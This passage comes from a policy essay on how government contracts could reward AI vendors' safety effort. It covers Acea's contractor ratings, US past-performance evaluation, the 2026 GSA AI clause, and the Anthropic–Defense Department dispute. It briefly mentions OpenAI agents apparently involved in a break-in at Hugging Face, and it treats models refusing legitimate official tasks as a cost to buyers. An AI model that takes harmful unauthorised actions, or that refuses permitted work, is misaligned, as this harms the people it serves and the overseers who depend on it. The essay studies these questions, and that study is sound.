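| Fences, signs and order on site | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Quality of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Documents | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

The rise began with the announcement, not with the new inspections two months earlier, so contractors were probably responding to the promised reward and not just to being watched. In support of this, they improved most where an improvement would raise their rating most. Before the announcement, compliance was about 2.5 percentage points lower for each extra point of weight an item carried in the rating, and afterwards it was about 1.3 points higher. Contractors also did better on items they could fix quickly and cheaply, such as helmets and warning signs.

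Most of the improvement happened within firms that already worked for Acea, which suggests the scheme worked more by reducing moral hazard than by replacing bad contractors with good ones. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the study. Of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, but they dropped out gradually, and their earlier winning bids were similar to those of the other firms.

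The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody scored other utilities' contractors on the same list for comparison. The baseline also covers only about two months. Such a large and lasting rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the data can't separate the effect of the promised reward from the effect of telling each firm how it was performing.

Contractors could also have neglected whatever was missing from the list, as the multitask problem predicts, but delays and cost overruns didn't get worse. Acea's engineers thought this was because the list covered everything that mattered about a job.

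### What the improvement cost

Andreyanov and colleagues compared Acea's prices with those that other Italian public buyers paid for similar work. They found no significant change over the whole period between the announcement and the first rated auction. Prices seem to have fallen at first by about 6% of the reserve price, as firms competed for contracts on which they could earn a rating, and then risen by about as much once all the firms had good ratings. Both changes became less certain when the researchers allowed for the fact that only one company had introduced the scheme.

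Acea got better work without paying more, which the researchers attribute to contractors earning less. Using 34 of the rated auctions, they estimated what would have happened if price alone had decided the winner. The winner's costs were slightly higher in the rated auctions, at 71.6% of the reserve price compared with 71.1%, because the lowest-cost firm didn't always win. But the winner's profit was lower, at 1.6% compared with 1.8%, or about €1,100 less per auction. A low-cost firm with a poor rating now competed on nearly equal terms with higher-cost firms that had good ratings, so it had to bid closer to its costs. These profit figures don't subtract what firms had already spent on improving their compliance.

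Acea's contractors complied even though they earned very little on each job, which seems to contradict the earlier analysis, in which a vendor needs a substantial rent before it will make an effort. Monitoring probably explains the difference. An inspector who visits a site can see whether there is a fence around it, so inspectors rarely took points from compliant contractors by mistake and were likely to catch the others. A small advantage in the next auction was therefore enough to make contractors comply.

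### Whether anyone was safer

The study measures compliance with safety rules but doesn't compare the number of accidents before and after the scheme began. It estimates the benefit using Heinrich's pyramid, a rule of thumb used by Acea's engineers, which assumes one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small departures from safe practice. By this calculation, the scheme prevented about 163,000 such departures a year, and therefore 0.54 to 0.82 fatal accidents. Multiplying this by the four workers on a typical site and by €1.62 million per life gives a benefit of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year.

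That figure is hard to believe. It implies that the scheme saved more than two lives a year, but the researchers' own search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. At the same value per life, preventing all four would have been worth about €0.4 million a year. The newspapers may have missed some deaths, and some of those 15 years may have come after the scheme began, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

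The evidence on blackouts is better, because the regulator collects the same figures from every distributor. Compared with other large distributors, Acea reduced the time its customers spent in long blackouts by about 43 minutes a year. (The paper says hours at one point, but its calculation uses minutes.) The researchers value this at €6.6 million a year. Acea's water service, which was not in the scheme, did not improve, so the company wasn't getting better at everything. Even under the researchers' worst-case assumption about prices, the scheme cost Acea €2.2 million a year. It therefore looks worthwhile on blackouts alone, provided the reduction came from better contractors and not from some other change to Acea's grid.

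### Why Acea gave it up

Acea held only 36 rated auctions before it went back to awarding contracts on price alone in June 2011. Contractors had strongly opposed the ratings, which is understandable given their lower profits. They also had fewer contracts to compete for, because Acea cut its auctions from 56 in 2010 to 34 in 2011 while the scheme's legality was in doubt.

The legal objection was that European procurement rules required buyers to judge the bid, not the bidder, so that officials couldn't favour local firms. Whether a rating based on objective inspections broke these rules remained in dispute. By then, new managers had replaced the scheme's designers and dropped it. A 2014 directive has since let buyers use past performance to limit who may bid, according to Todesco's *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids*.

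Compliance stayed above 90% after the ratings stopped counting. The inspections continued, and inspectors gained the power to stop work after a serious violation until the contractor proved it had fixed the problem. A stoppage costs the contractor money immediately, without waiting for a court or a future auction. The later results are therefore evidence for inspections backed by a quick sanction. The evidence for ratings comes mainly from the years before 2011, and much of it from a period when the ratings did not yet count but contractors expected that they would.

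### What an AI buyer could copy

Some of a vendor's safety work would fit on a list like Acea's. An inspector can check whether former employees still have access to the servers, whether the vendor tested the version the agency is using, and whether it reported incidents on time. For the half of the vendor's effort that we earlier assumed a buyer could verify, Acea's experience suggests that vendors would comply at little extra cost to the buyer, and perhaps before the first rated award.

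An agency would need to choose the weights carefully, because Acea's contractors responded to them closely and an AI vendor would probably do the same. If the agency gave most of the weight to documents because they are easy to check, it would get excellent documents but not necessarily safer systems. This mattered less at Acea because the list covered nearly the whole job. Engineers would not call any such list for AI complete, since the most valuable safety work is often looking for problems that nobody has thought of yet.

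Acea also had far more data than any AI buyer. Its engineers made 8,974 inspections of 634 contracts, about 14 per contract, and recorded more than 300,000 scores. An agency with one AI contract and one yearly review would fall short of Acea's minimum of seven inspections, so under Acea's rules the vendor would receive the average rating. Agencies could pool their inspections, which would work best for vendors that sell nearly the same system to all of them. They could also run automated tests every week, but those would measure how the system behaves, and only indirectly how hard the vendor worked to make it safe.

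### Experiments on repeated trade

Laboratory experiments can show whether a mechanism works when nothing else changes. In support of the renewal rule, Malcomson cites an experiment on unenforced agreements, reported in Brown, Falk and Fehr's *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). Buyers and sellers formed long-term relationships without being told to. Most buyers stopped making public offers that anyone could accept and made private offers to particular sellers. As under the renewal rule, they ended the relationship when quality was poor. In the relationships that lasted, sellers made a high effort and buyers gave them a generous share of the gains, which is the rule's rent.

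The same researchers later reversed the market so that sellers were scarce and could easily find another buyer. Repeated trade still produced high effort, because buyers paid good sellers more than the going rate. This is somewhat encouraging for a government buying from AI developers with plenty of other customers, although it must be willing to pay the extra.

These experiments differ from AI procurement in two ways. Buyers in the experiments learned exactly what quality they had received, so they never dropped a careful seller because of a false alarm. They could also make an offer only to a seller they trusted, which public buyers are often not allowed to do.

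Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) studied the harder case of goods whose quality customers can't judge, such as repairs. In their experiment with 936 participants, only the seller knew whether a customer needed a major or a minor treatment. A rule that prevented sellers from providing too little treatment greatly improved the results. Neither letting customers check which treatment they had received nor letting sellers build a reputation helped much. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but didn't make the market more efficient unless the rule was in force.

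An agency buying AI is more like these customers than like the buyers in the first experiment. The results suggest that it shouldn't rely on reputation to motivate effort it can't see. But in the laboratory, a computer perfectly enforced the rule against too little treatment, and a real buyer can't count on perfect enforcement.

### Ratings and new vendors

Buyers who reward past performance may shut out firms that have none. US senators raised this concern about federal contracts, and the GAO looked into it in 2011. Among dozens of procurement decisions, it found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. That could be because the ratings discourage newcomers from bidding, or because few would have bid anyway.

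*Past Performance and Entry in Procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested the concern with a game of three auctions. Two established firms bid in all of them. The lowest bidder won and then chose whether to deliver low quality or costlier high quality. Before the third auction, a new firm that could produce low quality more cheaply decided whether to enter or keep a fixed wage.

In some versions, a firm that delivered high quality was paid more than its bid if it won the next auction. With a 20% bonus, for example, a firm that bid 10 would be paid 12, so it could afford to undercut a rival with a poor record. The researchers varied the bonus for the new firm, which had no record.

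When the new firm received no bonus, rewarding past quality raised quality but reduced entry, as the senators had feared. When the new firm received a suitable bonus, both quality and entry could be higher than with no reward for past performance. The buyer paid only slightly more, and sometimes no more. Butler and colleagues had not expected this and could only guess at the reason. Firms may find it harder to keep prices high together when some start with an advantage.

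An agency could follow this by giving AI startups an average rating, as Acea planned to do for its newcomers. But a vendor with a bad record could then gain by reopening under another name, so the agency would have to check who owns and runs a new company, and perhaps whose model it uses. The experiment also showed everyone the quality after each auction, whereas agencies cannot fully observe the safety of AI products. If a rating is mostly noise, rewarding it benefits lucky vendors as often as careful ones.

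### The American record

The United States has used past performance in federal procurement for three decades, with much less encouraging results. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the "Past Performance" of Federal Contractors* describes the rules as they stood in 2015. Agencies had to evaluate most contractors above a certain contract value at least once a year. They rated quality, cost control, punctuality, management and the use of small subcontractors, and could also rate other matters, but there was no separate category for safety. Agencies had to consider past performance when they awarded most negotiated contracts, but each decided how much weight to give it.

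In 2009, the GAO estimated that agencies had completed only 31% of the required evaluations. It also found that officials often inflated ratings to avoid conflict with the contractor.

A buyer that relies on renewal has to pay more when reports are missing. If officials in the running example recorded only 31% of bad signals, and the buyer renewed the contract whenever the file contained none, the necessary rent would rise from 3.2 to about 8.2 a year. Inflated ratings do similar damage and are harder to notice because the file looks complete.

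Hawkins (2014), in *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*, interviewed eight officials from one military service, six of whom worked on information technology. Of the seven who discussed whether past-performance ratings helped to avoid poor contractors, four thought they didn't. One complained that nobody could predict a contractor's performance from "a ball of fluff". Officials had too little time to monitor the work, evaluators applied different standards, and contractors argued over individual words. But four of the six who discussed motivation thought the ratings encouraged contractors to do better. Hawkins found the officials through his own contacts, so these counts are weak evidence about federal officials in general, but the interviews help to explain why ratings become inflated.

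The person who writes an American evaluation often works with the contractor every day and may share the blame for what went wrong. One of the officials thought many ratings could have been much lower if the government had done its part properly. The contractor can dispute the rating, first with a more senior official and then in court, so the evaluator needs a detailed record to defend it. Acea's inspectors, by contrast, had no lasting tie to a contractor and gained nothing from a good or bad score. They only had to decide whether each item was in order.

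These problems would probably be worse for AI. A late delivery is easy to prove, but an official who suspects that a vendor tested carelessly may have only an impression as evidence. That official has a strong reason to rate the vendor "satisfactory" to avoid a dispute with its lawyers.

American ratings are also confidential. Only government staff and the contractor itself may see them, so a poor rating does not threaten a large AI developer's commercial business. Publishing the ratings would give contractors more to lose, but they would then dispute the wording even more.

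A simpler scheme avoids some of these arguments. According to Andreyanov and colleagues, the public utility in Los Angeles gives a contractor one point each time it breaks a term of its contract, and each point lasts 12 months. A contractor with three points may lose the right to bid for up to five years. An official has to establish only that the contractor broke a term. The scheme resembles the earlier rules that forgive a first bad signal. It would work for penalizing an AI vendor that missed a reporting deadline, but not one that ran unimaginative tests.

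### Bonuses that everyone receives

The Defense Department has also tried paying for good performance directly through award fees, which are bonuses whose size officials decide after judging the contractor's work. In 2005, the GAO reported that the department had paid an estimated $8 billion in such fees regardless of how the projects turned out. Officials had generally not tied the fees to results such as cost and schedule. They paid much of the money for merely satisfactory work, and sometimes let contractors earn missed fees in a later period.

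Only the part of a bonus that a vendor can lose motivates it. In the one-year version of the running example, the vendor needs a bonus of 20 that it receives only after a good signal. If officials also paid 18 of that after a bad signal, the effort would raise the vendor's expected income by just 0.2, a tenth of the effort's cost. To restore the incentive while still paying 90% of the bonus after a bad signal, the government would have to offer a bonus of 200.

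Most of the fees in the GAO's study were for weapons projects, and officials paid them even when they could see that a project was late or over budget. A bonus for AI safety would depend on much vaguer evidence, so an agency would do better to fix the conditions in advance, for instance by tying the bonus to a test that independent staff run and score.

### New rules since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, to remove provisions that neither the law nor sound purchasing required. A new regulation can't by itself abolish the evaluation of past performance, because Congress gave it a basis in law in 1994. Disputes over these evaluations continued in 2026. On 22 June, the GAO partly upheld a company's protest against how the Department of Veterans Affairs had evaluated past performance, as Perrone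 reports in *GAO Reminds Agencies that "Less Favorable" Doesn't Mean "Ignored"*. The department had used a shortcut that didn't match what it had told bidders it would do.

An agency that wants to reward AI vendors for safety has to state in the invitation to bid how it will judge their records, and then follow that method. Acea's contractors likewise knew the formula in advance, including the weight of each part.

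## What do government AI contracts check and reward now?

A contract motivates safety effort only if the buyer gets a signal about that effort, the signal affects how much money or business the vendor receives, and the vendor has future profit to lose. The most detailed American rule for buying AI is GSA contract clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It gives agencies several new signals, but a bad signal costs the vendor little beyond the profit it expected from the contract.

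### From the March draft to the clause in force

GSA wrote three versions in seven months. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to any contract for AI capabilities and banned components made or controlled by foreign entities. It also barred the AI system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although it wouldn't have required the vendor to retrain the model. This could have made AI systems less safe, because vendors prevent harm partly through rules about what their systems will refuse to do.

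The June revision covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only where they process government data. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also moved away from the March draft's broad licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. The revision protected vendors' trade secrets, capped some of their costs, and gave them a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

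GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It applies only if an LLM is a "material feature" of what the government buys and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it (Mondaq, 2026). A contractor that uses a chatbot in its own back office is exempt. A product like the gunshot detector in the city study would also be exempt, even if a federal agency bought it, because it doesn't depend on an LLM.

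The clause also covers only part of the supply chain, because contractors must pass its requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes an Nvidia executive saying that obligations should follow the data and "not the model's authorship". But the model's developer often makes the decisions that matter most for safety. If a contractor runs another company's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, so the clause may place no duty on the developer.

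The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns contractors that they remain responsible for the finished system even when they don't control the underlying model. They have to investigate their AI subcontractors but can rely on written statements and existing certificates, although the certificates don't cover a model's behaviour.

For now the clause is GSA policy, not a formal regulation, so the agency could withdraw it without a public comment period. MeriTalk reports that it applies to all new GSA solicitations for covered systems, and that GSA will add it in bulk to the contracts in its Federal Supply Schedule, the catalogue from which agencies order commercial products. Officials can also add it to other existing contracts, but *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires them to give the contractor something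 of value in return.

### What vendors must report

The clause sets a deadline for each of several kinds of news.

| What has happened | When the vendor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| It plans to add or replace an LLM | 30 days in advance |
| The developer is retiring a model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A change has weakened safety guardrails, increased bias or made answers less truthful | Within 7 days |
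| It has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice comes closest to revealing safety effort. The March draft also required the vendor to describe how it had evaluated the change and what trade-offs it had found, which would show an agency whether the vendor had done an evaluation. But the seven days began only when the vendor identified the problem, so a vendor that never tested its guardrails after an update would have had nothing to report. The draft also let the two sides rewrite the notice paragraph for each order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have negotiated it away.

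The requirement to report incidents within 72 hours is much narrower than it was in the March draft. The draft covered any confirmed or suspected security incident, while the final clause covers only those that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified only if it had put such data at risk. The 72 hours also start at discovery, so OpenAI could have reported on time even if it had taken a week to notice what its agents had done.

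If a benefits chatbot gave thousands of residents wrong advice, that probably wouldn't count as a security incident either. The vendor would tell the agency only if the error violated the clause or followed a change that made the system less truthful.

A duty to report also doesn't make reporting worthwhile unless the buyer punishes reported failures less than hidden ones. An official could show that leniency under the GSA clause, but a vendor can't count on it. The vendor may reasonably fear that if it reports a violation, the government will use the report as evidence for terminating its contract.

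The clause's record-keeping rules should make it easier to find out what went wrong. Vendors must preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident. According to MeriTalk, when a system works in several steps, such as searching documents before it answers, the vendor must also make a summary of the recorded steps available. An agency could then see whether a wrong answer came from an outdated document its own staff had supplied. If the agency excused the vendor in such cases, the vendor would be blamed less often for errors it didn't cause. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, and it doesn't cover how thoroughly the vendor tested the model before release.

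### The right to test

The government may run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft let it do so at any time on the system its employees were using, required the vendor to supply the tools, and let the government keep its test questions secret. A vendor can't prepare for a secret test or take it repeatedly and publish the best result. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency had no such testing rights when they wanted their planning tool tested.

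Earlier we considered a test of difficult cases that 10% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones fail. Suppose a buyer runs it every year and drops any vendor that fails. The vendor then needs a rent of about 0.8 a year to make the effort, compared with 3.2 in the running example.

But the agency has to use the right. If it had the staff to run the test only one year in five, on average, and had no other signal, the necessary rent would be 2.6, even if the vendor couldn't predict when the test would come. GAO found a shortage of technical experts, so many agencies may end up closer to that figure. GSA could help by running the same tests for all of them.

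Mixing safety with ideology is also a problem. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Suppose that disagreements about it made another 10% of both careful and careless vendors fail. The necessary rent would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, because careful vendors would need compensation for failing more often. An agency could avoid this by scoring safety separately and basing renewal on that score.

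Agencies can also ask for documents. The March draft let them request only what the vendor already produced for commercial customers, including accounts of known biases and performance figures. The final clause still entitles agencies to know how the vendor tests for "unbiased AI principles", although GSA removed the list of those principles. An agency may learn more about how a vendor checks for political slant than about how it looks for dangerous behaviour.

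### What a bad result costs the vendor

Under the final clause, the government can stop using the system at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". How much income a vendor loses from a suspension depends on how it is paid. A vendor that charges per query loses income immediately, but one that has already collected a flat yearly fee may lose nothing until renewal. Under GSA's standard commercial terms, payment is due ten days after the government receives a proper invoice or accepts the product, whichever is later, so an agency ordinarily can't withhold a year's fee until it has seen a year of signals.

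If the government terminates the contract for cause, it can charge the vendor for decommissioning the system, for example for removing it and moving the data. The final clause caps this charge at 25% of the affected order. The March draft had no cap, but it imposed the charge only on vendors that broke the unbiased AI principles, so a vendor that had neglected security would not have had to pay it.

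The charge is small compared with what the running example requires. If a vendor that lost the contract after a bad signal also had to pay a quarter of that year's price, the margin needed to make the effort worthwhile would fall only from 5.2 to about 5.1. Nearly all of the 20 at stake would still have to come from future profits.

The clause probably does more to keep that threat credible by making it easier for the agency to leave. Vendors must help the government move its data to another service in a standard format, and may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the move. GSA's commercial terms also require an official's express consent to renew a licence, which gives the agency a regular occasion to review the vendor's record.

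Under its rules, GSA may also consider debarring a vendor from federal contracts if its performance problems persist or affect more than one contract. The vendor gets 30 days to respond and can ask for a hearing on disputed facts. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) describes a separate rule on supply-chain risks, including cybersecurity and foreign control. If the vendor can't reduce the risk, officials may remove its products, decline to extend its contracts or terminate them.

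Under the rules, unless a company has been debarred, contracting officers should avoid repeatedly finding it unfit for contracts because of the same past performance, since that could amount to debarring it without the proper procedure. This protects vendors from losing all their government business over one false alarm, but it also reduces what a careless vendor stands to lose.

### The budget office memoranda

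Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget guide how agencies buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, encourages performance-based contracts and continued monitoring after the award. It also calls for agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, the policy behind the GSA clause's rules on moving data. Following it closely would give an agency most of the tools it needs to act on a bad signal. But the memorandum doesn't set how much weight safety should have in an award, so an agency could comply and still choose almost entirely on price and features.

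M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order that President Trump signed that July. Agencies may buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. The executive order also requires contracts to make vendors pay decommissioning costs if they break these principles and don't fix the problem in time. This is the only financial penalty in either policy. Truthfulness can affect safety in medicine or benefits advice, but a vendor could satisfy both principles with a model that is easy to hijack.

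### How agencies award the work

The Defense Department's four contracts with AI developers, in place by July 2025, all have the same $200 million ceiling, so the ceilings can't reward one vendor for being more careful than another. But the department may order much less than the ceiling. It can therefore send more orders to a vendor with good signals without changing any contract, as described in the section on volume shares. The vendors would have to know this in advance, as Acea's contractors did.

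In 2026 the department also reached agreements to use commercial AI on its classified networks. Few companies can work there, and a replacement would presumably need a lengthy security review. Access could therefore be worth a lot to a vendor, but the department would also find it hard to drop a vendor that has it.

Civilian agencies mostly buy through GSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule in August 2025. The listing lets agencies order the products but doesn't guarantee any sales. The head of GSA's purchasing service said it was looking for models that put truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias first, but he didn't list safety in the wider sense.

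GSA has one formula for dividing orders between two contractors. When it reserves part of a purchase, usually for small businesses, and the reserved and unreserved parts go to different companies, it aims to give each company half of the orders and allows neither more than 60%. The split doesn't depend on performance, but a similar formula could tie a vendor's share to its test results.

The developers then offered their products to agencies for almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic (which the government later excluded) each charged $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. If the GSA clause applied to a $1 order, the cap on decommissioning costs would be 25 cents, and withholding payment would cost the vendor at most $1.

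A vendor that gives its product away may have something to lose if it expects to charge a normal price later. Suppose the vendor in the running example charges nothing this year and knows that a bad signal will end the relationship. It will make the effort this year if it expects a margin of at least 5.2 in every later year. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the government will ever pay a normal price, that margin has to be about 8.4. If vendors keep undercutting each other after the free year ends, the margin may never be large enough to motivate the effort.

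The low price may also be meant to make an agency dependent on the product before it has to pay, which would make it harder for the agency to leave over a safety problem. An agency could use the free year to try a second vendor's product too, since the main expense would be staff time.

### Britain, the European Union and California

The United Kingdom publishes more about its suppliers than the United States does. The Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in February 2025, generally requires public bodies to set at least three performance indicators for any contract worth more than £5 million. They must assess the supplier against these indicators at least once a year and publish the result. They must also publish a notice if a supplier performs badly and doesn't improve when given the chance. Other public bodies and private customers can read these assessments, unlike American ones,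 so a British supplier has more to lose from a bad assessment.

Each public body chooses its own indicators, and an AI contract could easily have three that measure uptime, response times and user satisfaction. If one of them were the share of hidden safety tests that a system passed, every buyer could see the same evidence in the published scores. The Act also lets ministers put a supplier on a public debarment list. They can do this for poor performance, but each buyer then decides whether to exclude the supplier. That weakens the threat, since each agency may prefer to buy a popular product and leave it to others to exclude the supplier.

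The European Union's model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, call for closer checks on the vendor's work than either the GSA clause or the British Act. They follow the EU's AI Act, and the version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document its testing, keep logs and allow audits. An auditor could compare the supplier's risk plan with its test records, which is much better evidence of effort than a yearly count of incidents. But the clauses are voluntary, and they deliberately leave out payment and liability, so a buyer has to write those terms itself. Without them, a vendor that fails an audit has broken the contract but faces no stated penalty.

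California relies more on regulation than on purchasing. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer that doesn't report, or that breaks its own published plan, can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If neglect raised the chance of one $1 million fine by 10 percentage points, avoiding that added risk would justify spending only $100,000. The law helps buyers more through the disclosures it requires. A published plan gives an agency something definite to check, and it comes from the developer, which the GSA clause often doesn't reach. California's agencies also ask bidders to fill in a fact sheet about any generative AI they offer, but if nobody checks the answers, it has the same weakness as the GovAI Coalition's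 forms.

The table applies the three questions to each of these instruments. The last column depends as much on the vendor as on the rule.

| Instrument | Signal about safety effort | Effect on money or volume | Future profit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause: notices | Partial, and only of what the vendor finds | Only if an official acts on them | The contract's later profit |
| GSA clause: automated tests | Potentially good, if agencies run them | Suspension or non-renewal, at an official's discretion | The contract's later profit |
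| GSA clause: decommissioning costs | None of its own | Up to 25% of the order | Adds little |
| M-25-22 | Encourages monitoring | No set reward, but makes leaving easier | Unchanged |
| M-26-04 | Mostly about truthfulness and neutrality | Termination and decommissioning costs | The contract's later profit |
| Defence contracts | None built into the equal ceilings | Possible through the size of orders | Small for large developers |
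| Offers at nominal prices | None | Almost no payment to withhold | Only hoped-for later sales |
| UK Procurement Act | Depends on the chosen indicators | Published scores and possible exclusion | Other public and private contracts |
| EU model clauses | Good, through documents and audits | None unless the buyer adds it | Depends on the rest of the contract |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million | Mainly reputation with other customers |

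## Can vendors rely on the government to reward safety?

Nearly all of these instruments let someone decide how to respond to a bad signal, and none requires the government to keep a vendor with a good record. A vendor that pays for safety effort this year gets most of its reward later. In the running example, the contract is worth 22.2 to the vendor at the minimum margin, and 19 of that comes from future years. The vendor will make the effort only if it believes the buyer will drop it after a bad signal and otherwise keep it at the same price.

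A government may break either promise even if no one intends to cheat. Levin's limit on discretionary payments depends on what the buyer would lose if it ended the relationship, and an official who expects to leave the job soon would personally lose very little.

### What an unreliable buyer has to pay

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the government ends the contract for reasons unrelated to safety. The relationship then survives each year with probability 0.7, and the vendor's effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The necessary rent becomes

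2 × 0.37 / (0.63 × 0.10) + 2 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 11.7 + 1.0 = 12.7.

A reliable buyer has to pay a rent of only 3.2, so this buyer has to pay an extra 9.5 a year for effort that costs the vendor 2.

Failing to punish is less expensive. In the earlier example, the buyer that recorded 31% of bad signals needed a rent of only about 8.2.

Elections concentrate the risk in particular years. Suppose a new administration arrives every four years and replaces half of the existing vendors regardless of their records, but none are replaced this way in between. If the rent has to be the same every year, it must be 10.1, because it has to motivate the vendor even just before the change, when the vendor has the least reason to be careful. If the same total risk were spread evenly over the four years, a rent of 7.4 would be enough.

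The law generally requires American agencies to let other firms compete for a contract once it ends. If careful incumbents win only half of these competitions, vendors have less reason to invest in safety. The damage is smaller if the vendor's safety record counts for a lot in the new competition.

Annual budgets make it harder for agencies to promise future rewards. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so an official may sincerely want to reward a careful vendor with next year's business but lack the money. Staff turnover also makes promises less reliable, because a relational contract may exist only in the memories of the people who made it. A new contract manager may never learn that the agency had promised more orders after a year without safety problems.

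Dependence on a vendor weakens the threat instead, just as high switching costs do.

### When the buyer wants a different kind of safety

Most buyers want vendors to work on safety, even if they don't want to pay for it. A vendor may also forbid some uses of the system, even if the system would do exactly what the customer asked. The buyer can read these limits in the contract, so it doesn't have to motivate effort it can't see. But the two sides may disagree about whether the limits make anyone safer.

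Training a model to decline dangerous requests makes it harder to misuse, but may also make it decline a request from an official who is entitled to make it. GSA's March draft treated such refusals as a defect by banning those based on a vendor's discretionary policies.

Suppose safety effort still lowers the chance of an incident from 15% to 5%, but the more careful model also refuses a legitimate task in another 4% of years, and the buyer drops the vendor for that as well. A careful vendor now has a 9% chance of losing the contract, compared with 15% for a careless one, and the necessary rent rises from 3.2 to 6.7. If the careful model refused a legitimate task in 10% of years, both vendors would be equally likely to lose the contract, and no rent would make the effort worthwhile. The buyer may be right to count refusals, since refusing legitimate work is a failure too. But it should count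 them separately from incidents, or it will discourage safety effort.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest public conflict of this kind began with Anthropic's ban on using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department included both bans but allowed offensive cyber operations.

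That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. His case for the surveillance limit was largely about what the customer should be allowed to do, rather than reliability. He argued mainly that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

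On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Both gave the department up to six months to phase Claude out.

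Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified the designations, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on new contract language.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by an adversary.

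The challenge to the designation under the other law went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the government (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

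The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Both rulings could therefore stand. Lin's order still blocked the wider ban, while the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

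On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

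### Is a supplier that may refuse a risk?

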